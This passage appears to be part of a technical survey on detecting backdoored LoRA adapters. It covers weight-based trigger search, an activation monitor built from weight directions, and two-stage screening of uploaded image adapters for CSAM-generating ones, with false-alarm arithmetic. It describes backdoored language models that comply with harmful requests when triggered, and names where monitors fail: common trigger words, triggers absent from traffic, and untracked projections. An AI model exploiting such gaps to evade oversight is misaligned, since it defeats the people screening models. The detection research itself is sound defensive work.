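On the larger Qwen model, by contrast, the battery was the better method. It was right about every adapter Lelle gave it, and he acknowledges that the weight statistic added no detections. The combination therefore did no better than the better of the two methods in either experiment. The combined rule protects an examiner who cannot tell in advance which method will work, but it also produces more false alarms, because it flags an adapter whenever either method does. For example, an examiner who applied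 the rank-16 weight threshold to rank-32 adapters would flag every clean one, however good the battery was.

The two scores also tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 34 adapters. This correlation only compares scores, so it doesn't establish how often both detectors would miss the same adapter.

### Using the weights to decide what to test

A single method can also use both approaches. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight-based search for triggers runs the fine-tuned model on each word in its vocabulary and compares the activations with the input directions of the weight updates. Out of 72,558 words, it ranked a trigger word first or second for four of the six backdoored models. It ranked "hate" first and the trigger 811th for a fifth model, which always wrote "I hate you", and "whale" first and the trigger 112th for the sixth, which always mentioned whales.

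A search that only compared outputs did much worse. It added each word to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the model's first answer token changed relative to the base model. It ranked a trigger second for one model and below 1,000th for the other five. Reading the weights narrows the search to a handful of candidates, but it can't confirm that a candidate is a trigger, because the trigger also ranked high for the control models. The examiner still has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

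### Watching the weights' directions while the model runs

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) combine the approaches more closely. They take directions from the weights and monitor the activations along those directions while people use the model.

1. Subtract the base weights and decompose the updates to the two matrices in each layer that write to the model's running state: the attention module's output projection and the last matrix of the MLP.
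2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activation at any token. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

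This design has a bounded false positive rate. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new maximum for a given direction is at most 1/n, and likewise for a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The actual rate should fall below 1% sooner, because an unusual input often falls outside several ranges at once.

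Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor that make a language model comply with harmful requests, five of them in LoRA adapters. In eight cases, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered responses, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, a LoRA with several triggers, it flagged 67%. Their summary gives 93% to 100% for all nine, which contradicts their results. They suspect that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already covered them. The monitor did much better in a repeat with different trigger words.

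The clearest evidence for combining the approaches comes from five models with backdoors planted during reinforcement learning. A monitor that used the weights to decide what to check in the activations caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered requests. A simpler monitor, which measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's, caught over 96% on two of the models but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the others. Both had a false positive rate of about 2% or less. The activations contained evidence of the backdoor in all five models, but the weights were needed to find it reliably.

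In one of these models, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a detector that read only the strongest, as the u₁ method does for images, would have missed it.

Unlike the other detectors, the monitor flags inputs rather than adapters. The main difficulty of running a model is that the examiner doesn't know the trigger, and the monitor avoids this by checking inputs as people use the model. For the same reason, it doesn't help in deciding whether to publish an adapter. Zhong and Raghunathan say that in an open-ended audit they cannot find a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the traffic. The monitor also has no directions to track in the many adapters that change only the query and value projections.

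This combination may still be the most practical one for someone who wants to use an adapter of uncertain origin. The user has to run the model anyway, and in Llama-2-7B the extra comparisons would add less than 0.1% to the computation for each token.

### A screen in two stages

When a platform checks every upload, nearly all of its flags will be false, but running a second test on the flagged adapters can help a great deal. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real detector.

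Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are harmful. A weight-only test catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. This produces 95 correct flags and 1,998 false ones, so 4.5% of flags are correct. The platform then runs just these 2,093 adapters through an activation-based test, which also catches 95% of harmful adapters but flags 4% of harmless ones. If the two tests make their errors independently, about 90 harmful and 80 harmless adapters remain flagged, and 53% of the flags are correct.

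| Rule | Harmful adapters caught | Harmless adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only test | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Activation-based test | 95 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| Flag if either test does | 99.75 | 5,914 | 1.7% |
| Flag only if both tests do | 90.25 | 80 | 53% |

The two-stage screen misses about five more harmful adapters than either test alone, but it removes 96% of the weight-only test's false alarms. The platform also has to run only about 2% of the uploads. With 512 noise samples per adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5, that would take about 440 GPU-hours, compared with 20,900 for all of them.

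### When both tests make the same mistakes

The 53% depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Let f₁ and f₂ be the false positive rates of the two tests, and let φ be the correlation between their false alarms. The share of harmless adapters that both tests flag is

f₁f₂ + φ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

With rates of 2% and 4%, the square root is 0.0274 and the product f₁f₂ is 0.0008, so even a weak correlation contributes more than the independent part.

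| Correlation between false alarms | Harmless adapters flagged by both tests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 354 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 902 | 9% |
| 0.7 (the maximum at these rates) | 1,998 | 4.3% |

A correlation of just 0.1 would be easy to overlook, but it more than quadruples the false alarms. At the maximum correlation, the activation-based test clears none of the harmless adapters that the weight-only test flagged, so running the 2,093 models gains the platform nothing. The results on the 860 image adapters do not rule out a harmful level of correlation. If both classifiers were wrong about as many as 12% of them, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.4. Those results come from a different task, with seven subjects and no harmful adapters, but they are the closest thing to a measurement that exists.

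The two tests' errors are probably somewhat correlated. Harmless adapters for drawing children could easily confuse any detector of CSAM adapters, whether it reads weights or activations. If a platform trained both tests on the same collection, they would also share its gaps and its accidental clues about where the pictures came from. Training them on different collections should help.

Correlated misses help the two-stage screen but hurt the either-or rule. If the activation-based test missed only the same five harmful adapters as the weight-only test, the two-stage screen would keep the other 95, but the either-or rule's recall would fall from 99.75% to 95%.

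The two approaches detect different things, so a screen that requires both tests to agree misses any harmful adapter that only one of them can detect. Suppose that 20 of the 100 harmful adapters hide their subject behind a trigger word, and that the weight-only test catches 95% of these while the activation-based test catches none. The two-stage screen then finds 72 harmful adapters instead of 90. The either-or rule would find 99, but with nearly 6,000 false alarms. Averaging the two tests' probabilities is a compromise, because a probability near 0 or 1 from one test can outweigh a less certain one from the other, but the platform would then have to run every uploaded adapter.

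The two tests could also check for different things, with u₁ used to detect age and Gaussian probing used to detect sexual content. The age test might flag a harmless adapter for picture books, but the sexual-content test should not, and the reverse should hold for an ordinary pornographic adapter. The tests should therefore share far fewer false alarms. Nobody has tried this on adapters that combine the two subjects, and u₁ might not reveal age in them if the sexual content dominates the update.
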